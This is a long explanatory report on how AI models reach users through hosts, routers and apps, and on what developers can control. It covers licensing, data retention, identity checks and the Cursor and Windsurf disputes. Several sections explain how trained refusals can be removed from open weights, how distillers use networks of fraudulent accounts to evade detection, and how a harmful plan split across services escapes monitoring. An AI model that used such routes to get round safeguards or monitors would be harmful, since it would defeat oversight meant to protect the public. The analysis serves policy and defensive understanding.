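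Some hosts already had good reasons to cooperate. DigitalOcean's chief executive told Nellis and Baptista that companies pay developers for help running a model well and for early access to the next version. Early access may be a stronger incentive than the threat of a lawsuit, because a host that offers each new model the day it is released has an advantage over hosts that have to wait for the files.

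The largest cloud companies are harder to sign up. In August Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. They hadn't settled the revenue split, how to audit the number of tokens, or what data Moonshot could have. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* points out that the host both counts the tokens and pays Moonshot's share, so Moonshot would need a way to check the count. With access to prompts, Moonshot would regain some of the information about its model's use that it lost by publishing the weights. But many customers choose an American host to keep their data away from a Chinese company, so a host that agreed to share prompts could lose them.

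A host without its own agreement can sometimes offer K3 through another company. Microsoft lists K3 in its catalogue as *FW-Kimi-K3*, but Fireworks runs the model. Microsoft warns that customers' data leaves Microsoft's systems when they use it.

Hosts may also impose terms on their customers that aren't in the public licence. Databricks, which sells access to Kimi models, forbids customers to use the models' output to build competing AI systems, and it can suspend customers whom it reasonably suspects of doing so. The K3 licence contains no such ban, so a customer who downloads K3 has more freedom than one who uses a Kimi model through Databricks. Moonshot may have asked for the ban, though Databricks doesn't say so, and its terms don't mention K3 by name.

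Moonshot requires companies that host K3 to sign a contract, which brings it revenue but also makes its American business easier for the US government to shut down. US officials would have found it difficult to stop American companies from hosting K3 if those companies had only downloaded a public file. Interconnected argues that a signed agreement with Moonshot is much easier to prohibit, because it is clearly a business transaction with a foreign company.

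### Publishing later, or publishing less

Moonshot launched K3 on its own apps and API on 16 July 2026, and released the weights on 27 July. For those 11 days, Moonshot had the same control over K3 as the developer of a closed model. It could record requests, change the safeguards or withdraw the model.

A developer could use such a period to watch how people misuse a model and fix the problems it finds while it still can. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives a more practical reason for the gap: the company was working with hosts and the makers of open-source software to get K3 running reliably. Moonshot was also the only company offering K3 when interest was highest, but it lacked the computing power to take full advantage and, according to Interconnected, had to pause new sign-ups.

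Eleven days is a short delay, about a tenth of the time between K3's launch and the release of K3.1 Pro's weights. A longer delay would have brought in more revenue and allowed more testing, but hosts and customers might have chosen another open-weight model.

Developers can also keep their best model closed and publish smaller ones. OpenAI does this, and its open model, gpt-oss-120b, is far behind its closed GPT-6 Astra. The newsletter AI Central reports that Alibaba had planned to do the same, publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes" and keeping the most capable ones for paying customers. Alibaba changed course with Qwen3.8, when it published a model from its top "Max" class for the first time.

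The downloadable version of Alibaba's largest model handles only text and always reasons before it answers. The paid version, Qwen3.8-Max, also accepts images, can answer without reasoning first and comes with built-in tools. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* says the download lacks the paid version's context window of a million tokens, but Qwen says users can extend it to that length. Buyers of the paid version depend on Alibaba for these extras. Other companies may be able to train the published model to handle images, but that takes work, and the result may not be as good.

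Moonshot withholds less than Alibaba. Dell's copy of the K3 model card describes K3 as Moonshot's most capable model to date, and the published version can handle images. Moonshot therefore relies more than Alibaba on its licence and contracts.

### Safeguards inside the weights

Unlike a host's filters, the safeguards that a developer trains into a model are part of every copy.

Developers usually try to limit harmful use through refusal training. They give the model many harmful requests during training and reward it for declining them, until a refusal becomes the most likely answer. This changes which requests the model answers much more than it changes the information stored in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can remove the trained refusals for a tiny fraction of the cost of training the model.

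Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove by training models to resist later changes. Qi, Wei and colleagues retested two such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the test, such as a different random seed, could defeat the protection. The original tests had made the methods look more durable than they were.

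Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better so far. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with texts relevant to biological weapons removed. To save money, they used a list of terms to find documents that might be relevant, then had a small language model examine those more closely. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

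The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, but the models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few dozen steps, and the best one tested for comparison did more than ten times worse than filtering. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

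This is the best evidence that a safeguard can survive publication, but it has important limits. The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the roughly 550 billion on which each model had been trained, and someone with more data and computing power could go further. The researchers measured knowledge with test questions as a stand-in for real weapons work. They also found that a filtered model could use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool, which most apps built on large models now include.

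It is also uncertain how well the method would work for a model like K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters. A model that reasons well might use the ordinary biology that remains to work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering is unlikely to help much against misuse for hacking, because hacking requires largely the same skills that make a model good at programming. And a developer has to choose what to filter before training begins. If it learns of a new danger afterwards, it can't remove the knowledge from copies that people already have.

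Since safeguards may fail, a developer can also test how dangerous the model would be without them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss and described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles in a programming environment.

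Even after this training, gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It added at most slightly to what other open-weight models could already do in biology. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The method is sensible for any developer, because it doesn't assume that users will leave the safeguards in place. But the result applies only to gpt-oss, which the researchers compared with models from mid-2025. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. Reuters cites an Artificial Analysis assessment that K3 performs about as well as GPT-5.5, which is much newer than o3. The developer of a model like K3 can't rely on OpenAI's finding and would have to repeat the test, preferably before publishing the weights.

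## What control do developers of closed models keep when access runs through other companies?

The developer of a closed model can correct it overnight, refuse a request or cut off a customer's access. But a request sent through an app or a router arrives under the account of the company that runs that service, and the developer may know nothing about the person who typed it. The developer's control over that person depends largely on what the companies in between have agreed to do.

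### Contracts and usage policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish standard terms for businesses that use their APIs. In 2025, all three barred customers from using a model's output to develop competing models, and Anthropic also barred them from reselling access without its approval. Each developer also has a usage policy that prohibits uses such as making weapons. An app maker that accepts the terms takes on responsibility for what its users do.

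Suppose the coding assistant from the earlier example buys Claude through OpenRouter, and one of its users asks for malware. The user has a contract with the app maker, the app maker with OpenRouter, and OpenRouter with Anthropic. OpenRouter's terms require its customers to follow the rules of each model's developer, so Anthropic's usage policy formally applies to the user. In practice, Anthropic has to ask OpenRouter to act against the app maker, who then has to find the user and close the account. Anthropic could cut off OpenRouter altogether, but that would punish many customers for what one person did. A threat to cut off a small app is more credible.

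OpenAI typically negotiates custom contracts with large partners. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, these contracts are meant to make sure the partner follows OpenAI's terms and to provide for safety at scale. They can also let OpenAI cancel if the partner gets a new owner.

### Who the customer is, and where

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before they could use some of its advanced models through the API. A router's customers haven't shown OpenAI any ID, but OpenRouter offered one of these models, o3, only to customers who supplied their own OpenAI key, so OpenAI still did the check.

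OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all leave China off their lists of countries where they sell API access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the company also doesn't sell to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Its September 2025 rule excludes any business more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region. A seller can use billing addresses and network locations to enforce a country limit, but enforcing an ownership limit requires finding out who owns the customer. A company that runs a router may never check this when it takes a card payment from a small firm in Singapore.

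Cloud partners can also set different access rules from the developer's. When OpenAI started blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, Microsoft said that its own service hadn't changed and that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models hosted in data centres outside China.

### Identifiers, rate limits and restricted versions

OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs have a field for a code that stands for the end user. If an app fills it in, OpenAI or Anthropic can block one person without blocking the app's other users. The code doesn't reveal a name, and the two companies have to trust the app to assign it honestly.

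Rate limits cap how much an account can use in a given time. They slow down a direct customer who tries to send millions of requests, but a router's account needs a limit high enough for all its customers together. One customer's burst of requests may be barely noticeable in the total, so the router has to set its own limits.

Developers keep more control when they limit a model's full abilities to selected customers. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would give the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra only to a small group of testers. To enforce this, OpenAI only has to recognise those testers. It needs no information about other users, who get a version that refuses advanced cyber requests even when they reach it through another company.

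Developers sell leading models through other companies despite these weaknesses. OpenRouter can get Claude Opus 5 from three suppliers. The coding app Cursor has offered the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, since December, though it nearly lost OpenAI's models altogether.

### Cursor and OpenAI

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor and proposed to shut off access on 12 November. That was 76 days away, the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor could keep using the existing models until then but would not get any new ones, including Astra.

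OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It pointed out that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI, another part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms of service by training on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI gave Astra as a further reason, because more capable models made the company more accountable for how customers used them.

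Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". He said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Musk wrote that he couldn't care less, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

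OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since it sells its own coding agent, Codex. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, treats the withdrawal as OpenAI using access to its models against a competitor.

OpenAI left Cursor's users other ways to reach its models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that they could have installed OpenAI's Codex extension inside Cursor, or connected their own OpenAI keys for chat and agent work, though not for autocomplete, background agents or several other features. With their own keys, developers would have used the same models in the same app, and Cursor's software would still have handled the answers. If OpenAI's main fear was that SpaceX would collect those answers for training, this was an incomplete remedy, although it would have reduced the traffic and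 put each user under a direct contract with OpenAI. The arrangement better fits a narrower aim, to end the specially negotiated terms on which OpenAI supplied a rival it distrusted.

Claude was still available in Cursor, as Tom's Guide points out, although Anthropic competes with Cursor through its own coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic had agreed to get computing power from SpaceX, so it had a reason to stay on friendly terms.

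OpenAI never cut Cursor off. It extended the deadline in November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed Cursor to Grok Build that week. The deal includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams but didn't describe it. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

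Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the protections or the money persuaded OpenAI. In August it cited Astra as a reason for caution, but by December it was supplying Astra to the same owner. Either the new protections are much stronger than the old contract, or the original concern was partly a bargaining position.

### Windsurf and Anthropic

Anthropic had earlier restricted another coding app, Windsurf, with far less warning. In June 2025 Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given the company less than five days' notice before withdrawing nearly all the capacity Windsurf bought directly for the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion.

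Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan gave two reasons at a TechCrunch event that week. He said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for customers who would stay. Neither reason concerned misuse. Windsurf's users could still connect their own Anthropic keys.

The two reasons are hard to separate, since a company short of computing power would naturally cut off first a customer that a competitor is about to own. But after OpenAI's purchase fell through in July and another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf, Claude was soon back in the app. Anthropic's shortage is very unlikely to have ended in six weeks, so OpenAI's expected ownership probably mattered more.

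### Subscriptions in other companies' tools

Anthropic's limits on subscriptions have more to do with capacity. Claude subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, while API customers pay by the token. In early 2026, many subscribers connected their accounts to OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model work on tasks around the clock.

An agent of this kind can use far more than a subscription pays for. The 50-step task described earlier sends the model about 2.5 million tokens, which would cost $7.50 through an API at $3 per million input tokens. Ten such tasks a day would cost $2,250 a month, not counting the output, while a subscriber might pay $200. A provider can store its calculations for the repeated text and charge less for it. If that text costs a tenth of the normal price, the monthly bill falls to about $310, still well above the subscription.

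凤凰网's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, sets out what Anthropic did about this.

- Early in 2026 it changed a setting on its servers, and OpenClaw and several similar tools suddenly stopped working with subscriptions.
- In mid-February it revised its terms so that subscribers could use their login only in Claude Code and on Claude's own site.
- On 4 April it stopped covering outside tools under subscriptions. An estimated 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running at the time.
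- In mid-June it announced a separate monthly credit for agents, and withdrew the plan about two hours later.

The article also claims that subscriptions had been unlimited, but Anthropic's emails to customers referred to "subscription limits", so that can't be quite right.

Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that Anthropic hadn't designed its subscriptions for the way third-party tools like OpenClaw use them and was giving priority to customers of its own products and API. Subscribers could still use OpenClaw if they bought extra usage or an API key. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that Anthropic also gave them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and offered refunds.

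OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had by then joined OpenAI, suspected another motive. In The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy* (2026), he accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its closed product and then locking out open source. Cherny, who had contributed code to help OpenClaw reuse stored calculations more efficiently, replied that the problem was an engineering one.

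Cherny's explanation is believable because the numbers are so lopsided and because Anthropic kept selling the same access by the token. A company worried about dangerous agents wouldn't have let people run them at a higher price. But Steinberger also has a point, since the subscription still covers Anthropic's own coding tool, while a subscriber who wants to use a competing tool pays twice.

### Distillation as a problem of access

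Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many prompts, saves the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. If the answers include the strong model's written reasoning, the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the result. The developer can also have the strong model grade the weaker one's attempts and use the grades in training.

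Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms, but each request can look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt would raise no objection, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are a sign of distillation. A developer can see this pattern only if it can connect the accounts, which is harder when access is bought through intermediaries.

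On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use and image analysis |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, and censorship-safe versions of political questions |

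MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the total, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1%. The average is under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

If each of the 16.5 million answers ran to 2,000 tokens, they would total 33 billion tokens and cost about $500,000 at $15 per million. A developer that can afford to train a large model can afford that, so access rules are more likely than price to limit a competitor.

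Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. These details make the accusation more convincing, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records.

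None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. OpenAI made a similar complaint that month to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs systematically.

The accusation also started an argument about where normal industry practice ends and improper distillation begins (Fortune, 2026). Fortune writes that Anthropic accused the companies of violating corporate law, but in its post, Anthropic mentions only its terms of service and regional restrictions. Musk has admitted that xAI, an American developer, also trained on a competitor's outputs.

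Anthropic presents distillation mainly as a security problem. It argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that distillation undermines US limits on exporting advanced chips to China. Both concerns are reasonable, but Anthropic also has a good commercial reason to fight distillation, because it helps competitors sell cheaper models.

The claim that the Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on American models is harder to assess. If DeepSeek's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 300 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the text used to train a large model. A few well-chosen examples can have a disproportionate effect, so we can't tell how large the effect was from the number of exchanges.

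### The October countermeasures

In February Anthropic described its first defences, which included programs that look for distillation patterns, stricter checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, and exchanges of technical information with other developers and cloud companies. On 12 October it reported early evidence, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), that new methods had reduced the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

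The new methods mostly protect Claude's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier (a program that sorts requests) to block attempts to extract it, and penalises persistent offenders. The penalties include bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests.

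The 90 to 99% reduction is in the data that distillers obtain. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same reduction. The number of attempts may not have fallen nearly as much, although the summary above the article describes the drop as one in attacks. Anthropic can also count only the distillation it detects, so the figure might not include distillers who have switched to less conspicuous requests or who make do with Claude's final answers.

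Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate at less than 0.1%. If that means one harmless request in 1,000, and the errors fall at random, an agent that makes 50 requests has an almost 5% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. But the errors probably cluster in work that resembles distillation, such as research on how models reason, and most customers would never notice them.

Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and cited Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, as a new example. The Straits Times writes that Z.ai attempted to distil Claude's abilities, while The Tribune writes that it extracted cyber abilities from leading American models. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

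The defences also cost Anthropic money. It says it turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue. At $5 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $5 million. The lost revenue supports Anthropic's claim to have a motive beyond profit, but the company may still make more than it loses if the defences delay a competing model by a few months.

### The market for resold access

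Distillers are only one group of relay customers. Others live in countries where the developers don't sell, and want the model for the same reasons as anyone else. Some could buy directly but want to pay less, and half of the 20 relays in the study described earlier charged less than the developer. A relay can undercut the official price, for example, by reselling accounts that get a discount or a flat rate, or by quietly substituting a cheaper model.

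Anthropic says distillers get access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts, spread across its own API and several cloud platforms. When it bans one account, another replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Because some of the accounts are on cloud platforms, Anthropic needs those companies' help to act against such a network. Banning the accounts also cuts off customers whose only violation was buying Claude from an unauthorized seller.

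The relay market persists because people excluded by country limits still want the models and can easily move to another relay if one closes. Tighter checks raise the relays' costs and probably their prices, but they also leave more people with no official way to buy access. Chinese open-weight models give some of these customers a legal and much cheaper alternative. These models probably draw off a good deal of the ordinary demand, but less of the demand for difficult work, where the leading closed models are still clearly better.

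The developer mostly loses knowledge about its users when they go through a relay. If someone uses Claude this way to plan a crime, Anthropic may detect the request and close the account, but the account belongs to the relay. Anthropic can't warn the real user, keep them from coming back through another relay or tell the police who they are. It also can't reliably say how many people use its models in China.

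Sometimes the user doesn't know which model they are using either. According to The Tribune, Anthropic found that someone had routed queries meant for Moonshot's Kimi models to Claude. One query, which Anthropic linked to China's People's Liberation Army, was a request for an analysis of closed-circuit television surveillance. If Anthropic is right, a user connected to a military it refuses to serve got access to Claude by asking for an open-weight model.

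## What can hosts, routers and apps see, record and block?

Anthropic could read the surveillance query because its own model was answering it. Any company that runs a model can read what users send, and so can most companies that pass the text along.

Encryption in transit doesn't stop hosts, routers and apps from reading prompts. The usual kind, TLS, protects text between two machines, and the receiving machine decrypts it. A request to the coding assistant from the earlier example is encrypted three times, on its way from the user to the app, from the app to the router and from the router to the host. Each company's software therefore has the plain text. The router has to decrypt the message to get the model's name and the settings, which arrive with the prompt, and the host needs the words to turn them into tokens. On its *Security & Compliance* page, Hugging Face promises TLS for requests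 that go through its service. This prevents someone on the same café network from reading a prompt, but Hugging Face and the host can still read it.

### Who has which powers

These tables show what each company can do with a request that goes through an app and a router. What it actually does depends on its policies.

**An open-weight model at an independent host**

| | Read the prompt | Identify the person | Keep logs | Filter content | Close an account |
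|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | Yes | Often, from login and payment | Yes | Yes | The person's |
| Router | Yes | Rarely; it knows the app maker | Yes | Yes | The app maker's |
| Host | Yes | Rarely; it knows the router | Yes | Yes | The router's |
| Model developer | No | No | No | Only through refusals trained into the weights | No |

**A closed model**

| | Read the prompt | Identify the person | Keep logs | Filter content | Close an account |
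|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | Yes | Often, from login and payment | Yes | Yes | The person's |
| Router | Yes | Rarely; it knows the app maker | Yes | Yes | The app maker's |
| Host, if a cloud partner runs the model | Yes | Rarely; it knows the router | Yes | Yes | The router's |
| Model developer | Yes, if it runs the model; otherwise by agreement with the partner | Rarely | As for reading | Yes, in training and usually around the model | The router's; it can also ask the router to block a customer |

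The two tables differ most in the developer's row. Together AI's *Privacy and security* page says that the company runs DeepSeek's models in its own North American data centres and that DeepSeek receives none of the requests. When a host forwards text to a closed model's developer, the developer's rules apply. DigitalOcean, for example, leaves the handling of such data to the recipient's policies.

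A closed developer can also ask a router to suspend a customer's access to a model without knowing who that customer is. Under OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), the router may suspend access at the provider's request, and the customer then has to settle the matter with the provider.

OpenRouter knows more about people who use it directly. Its home page shows that they can sign up with a Google or GitHub account, or with MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet. They can also pay in cryptocurrency. According to its *Privacy Policy* (2025), OpenRouter collects IP addresses, but someone who signs up and pays with a wallet may reveal little else.

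### What the companies keep

Many hosts advertise zero data retention, which means that they don't store prompts and answers after processing them.

| Company | Prompts and answers stored by default? | Used for training? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | No, apart from exceptions for abuse | No; customers can opt in to product improvement |
| Hugging Face | No; debugging logs without user data for up to 30 days | No |
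| Together AI | No, for new organisations | Only if the customer opts in |
| Fireworks | No, for open models | Nothing stored to train on by default |
| Amazon Bedrock | No | No |
| Google Vertex | Only flagged prompts, for up to 90 days | No |

The Bedrock and Vertex entries come from OpenRouter's descriptions of those services, not from contracts with Amazon or Google. 一色, who edits a Japanese publication on AI, reproduces the Bedrock entry and also lists Anthropic as keeping prompts for 30 days. Hugging Face now sends requests for language models to OpenRouter, so OpenRouter's rules also affect Hugging Face's customers.

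Together AI now turns prompt storage off by default for new organisations. According to an earlier version of its documentation, storage was on unless an administrator switched it off, so older organisations would do well to check their setting. With storage off, customers can't use "passthrough" models, for which Together forwards prompts to another company.

Under Fireworks' *Zero Data Retention* policy, prompts can still stay in temporary memory for several minutes so that the machine can reuse its calculations. An older copy of the policy excludes two services that need storage to work, including one that processes requests in batches (Fireworks). Together and Fireworks both keep metadata, such as the number of tokens in each request. This metadata doesn't contain the text, but it can show when a company's staff work and how much they rely on a model.

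OpenRouter lets customers limit their requests to zero-retention hosts. For self-serve accounts, this still allows endpoints with "Safety Retention", where a provider may keep text to prevent abuse, unless the customer changes a second setting. OpenRouter excludes these endpoints by default for enterprise accounts. The zero-retention limit doesn't cover add-ons such as web search, whose operators have their own policies. Vercel, a competing router, doesn't charge for zero retention when a customer sets it on individual requests, but charges $0.10 per 1,000 requests when a team turns it on for everything.

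OpenRouter itself stores prompts only if the customer agrees or an abuse exception applies, but it looks at a small sample to sort prompts by subject for its usage rankings. It says it stores the results anonymously. Customers who let it use their prompts and answers get a 1% discount, and in return the terms give OpenRouter a permanent right to use the text and to sell it in anonymised form. OpenRouter says it has never sold or licensed prompt data. But removing a name from an account record doesn't remove the names inside a pasted contract or medical letter, so the discount is a poor bargain for anyone who handles such documents.

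### Identity checks, bans and filters

These companies mostly ask for contact and payment details, not proof of identity. Together's privacy policy lists usernames, email addresses, IP addresses and company titles among the data it may collect (Together AI). OpenRouter bans false identities and multiple accounts for one person, but its terms provide only for contact details, such as an email address, at registration. It can ask for more information later if it needs to confirm that a customer is following a model developer's rules. Anthropic, whose models are closed, requires business customers to cooperate when it wants to verify who they are and what they use Claude for.

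OpenRouter also prohibits illegal use and reselling access. Testers need its written approval before they try to get past a model's safeguards. OpenRouter often decides within five business days and warns that people who test without approval will probably lose their accounts.

Hosts differ more in how much they filter. Together says it doesn't add system prompts or "layer censorship on top" of the models it hosts, so most refusals there come from the model's own training. OpenRouter reserves the right to screen prompts for known child sexual abuse material and malware. It planned to extend the abuse-material screening to every request from 27 October 2026, including those with zero retention. Staff may review and keep whatever the system flags.

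US law requires OpenRouter to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Closed developers also report it to NCMEC. OpenAI compares uploads with known images, uses a classifier to look for new ones, and bans the accounts involved. Anthropic reported 859 images between April 2024 and March 2025, all from services it runs itself, and left screening on partners' services to the partners.

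A report to NCMEC is more useful if it identifies someone. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises app makers to keep usable records and identifiers, and mentions that NCMEC's form can include IP addresses and device IDs. A host that receives prompts through an app and a router usually has neither for the person who typed them.

The number of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) reports sent to NCMEC is a poor measure of how much abuse passes through hosted models. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Amazon filed hundreds of thousands of reports in the first half of 2025 that were marked as involving generative AI, but companies mark reports this way for different reasons.

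For other crimes, the companies' policies mainly cover requests from the authorities. Together promises to tell a customer about a police request and give them a copy, unless the law forbids it. OpenRouter's 2025 policy also allows it to hand over information when it believes in good faith that this would protect someone's rights, property or safety.

### Promises and outside checks

The retention policies above are promises. Outside auditors have checked parts of the companies' security, but those checks don't establish that nobody kept a particular prompt.

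Hugging Face's main site has a SOC 2 Type 2 certification, for which an auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. The certification doesn't cover outside hosts, which are responsible for their own security. OpenRouter's 2025 policy mentions independent audits and certifications, and Fireworks offers audit reports to customers. Such audits make carelessness less likely. But LiveKit, which sells access to voice and language models, says that zero retention "is not a certification or a standard test".

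Customers also can't easily test whether a host secretly keeps their prompts. They can detect a substituted model from its answers, but keeping copies of prompts doesn't change the answers.

OpenRouter tracks each endpoint's data policy and assumes the worst if it can't establish one, but its terms give no warranty about what hosts do with data. When a customer connects a private endpoint and declares it to be zero-retention, OpenRouter routes on that declaration without verifying it. The leak that led OpenRouter to remove three hosts in November shows why a stated policy shouldn't be treated as a guarantee. Text can also leak while a host is processing it, even if the host never stores it.

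### A harmful request in pieces

Some harmful plans look harmless when they are split across conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another.

Suppose a person who wants to break into a company's network spreads four such requests over several services.

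| Request | Account | Who receives the text |
|---|---|---|
| Known weaknesses in the company's file-server software | Login at coding app A | App A, OpenRouter, host 1 |
| How to set up remote access to a server | Login at coding app B | App B, OpenRouter, host 2 |
| What a security product records | The person's own OpenRouter account | OpenRouter, host 3 |
| An email asking staff to install an update | Account with a closed model's developer | That developer |

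Each host sees a single question of a kind that system administrators ask every day. Each app also receives only one question, along with a login. The developer of the closed model sees an email that could come from any IT department, and the developers of the open-weight models see nothing.

OpenRouter handles three of the four requests, each under a different account. Two of these requests arrive from the app makers' servers, so neither the IP address nor the payment details link them to the person. OpenRouter deletes the text if it follows its default policy. Screening for abuse material and malware wouldn't flag any of these questions.

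The parts of a larger request can end up at different hosts even if nobody intends it. With the three hosts in the earlier pricing example, the default draw sends three separate requests from one account to the same host only about 40% of the time.

Longer retention at each host wouldn't reveal the plan by itself. If all three hosts kept everything for 30 days, each would still have one ordinary question. Someone would have to combine the records and know that the accounts belonged to one person. The records would be more useful after an attack, when investigators with a suspect's laptop could ask each company for the rest. (How often people actually misuse hosted models in this way is a separate question.)

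### The argument over retention

Closed developers have more to gain from keeping records, because they receive all the requests that a customer sends to their models. Anthropic announced in 2026 that business customers of its most capable models would have to let it keep records for 30 days. It expected the rule to be unpopular but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. It later announced that companies that need zero retention would hold the records themselves.

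OpenAI had proposed a similar system, called Private Safety Processing, in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with a key that only the customer has. Software looks for patterns across related conversations and sends OpenAI an alert with a category and a severity, but no conversation text. The customer can examine the full alert and decide whether to share more.

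This might catch an employee who splits a plan over several conversations. It seems less likely to connect accounts at two different customers whose records sit on separate machines, and it wouldn't cover the open-weight hosts in the example. OpenAI designed it for eligible business and API customers, so the rules for consumer subscribers don't change.

The privacy case for zero retention is strong. Prompts contain financial records, health data and unpublished research, and text that was never stored can't later be stolen, handed to a court or transferred to the company's next owner. OpenRouter's and Together's privacy policies both allow them to transfer personal data if the company is sold, and OpenRouter has just been sold.

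Services that need no account also protect people, because there is no name to attach to the text. This can matter to someone who wants advice about leaving a violent partner, or about a sexuality that their country punishes, and who has good reason not to trust any company's promise. DuckDuckGo's chat service, Duck.ai, works without an account, and the company says it anonymises requests before they reach a host and never stores prompts. But such a service can't effectively ban anyone, because a person whose IP address is blocked can come back with another.

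Zero retention seems better on balance for independent hosts. If dozens of companies stored every prompt they received, private text could leak from many more places, and each company would still see only fragments of a customer's activity. The case for keeping records is stronger for the developer of a leading closed model, which sees more of each customer's activity and whose models can do more harm.

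### Hosts, countries and free models

A more ordinary risk for most users is that their text goes somewhere they didn't expect. 一色 warns that OpenRouter may send prompts to a Chinese host, for example, unless the customer pins a host. He isn't worried about the research paper titles he translates through OpenRouter every day, but he would treat a company's internal documents differently.

A model can run in a different country from the one where it was developed. DeepSeek's models, for example, run in North America when Together hosts them. OpenRouter can restrict processing to the EU or the US, but only for customers on its Business and Enterprise plans. Other customers can list the hosts they accept.

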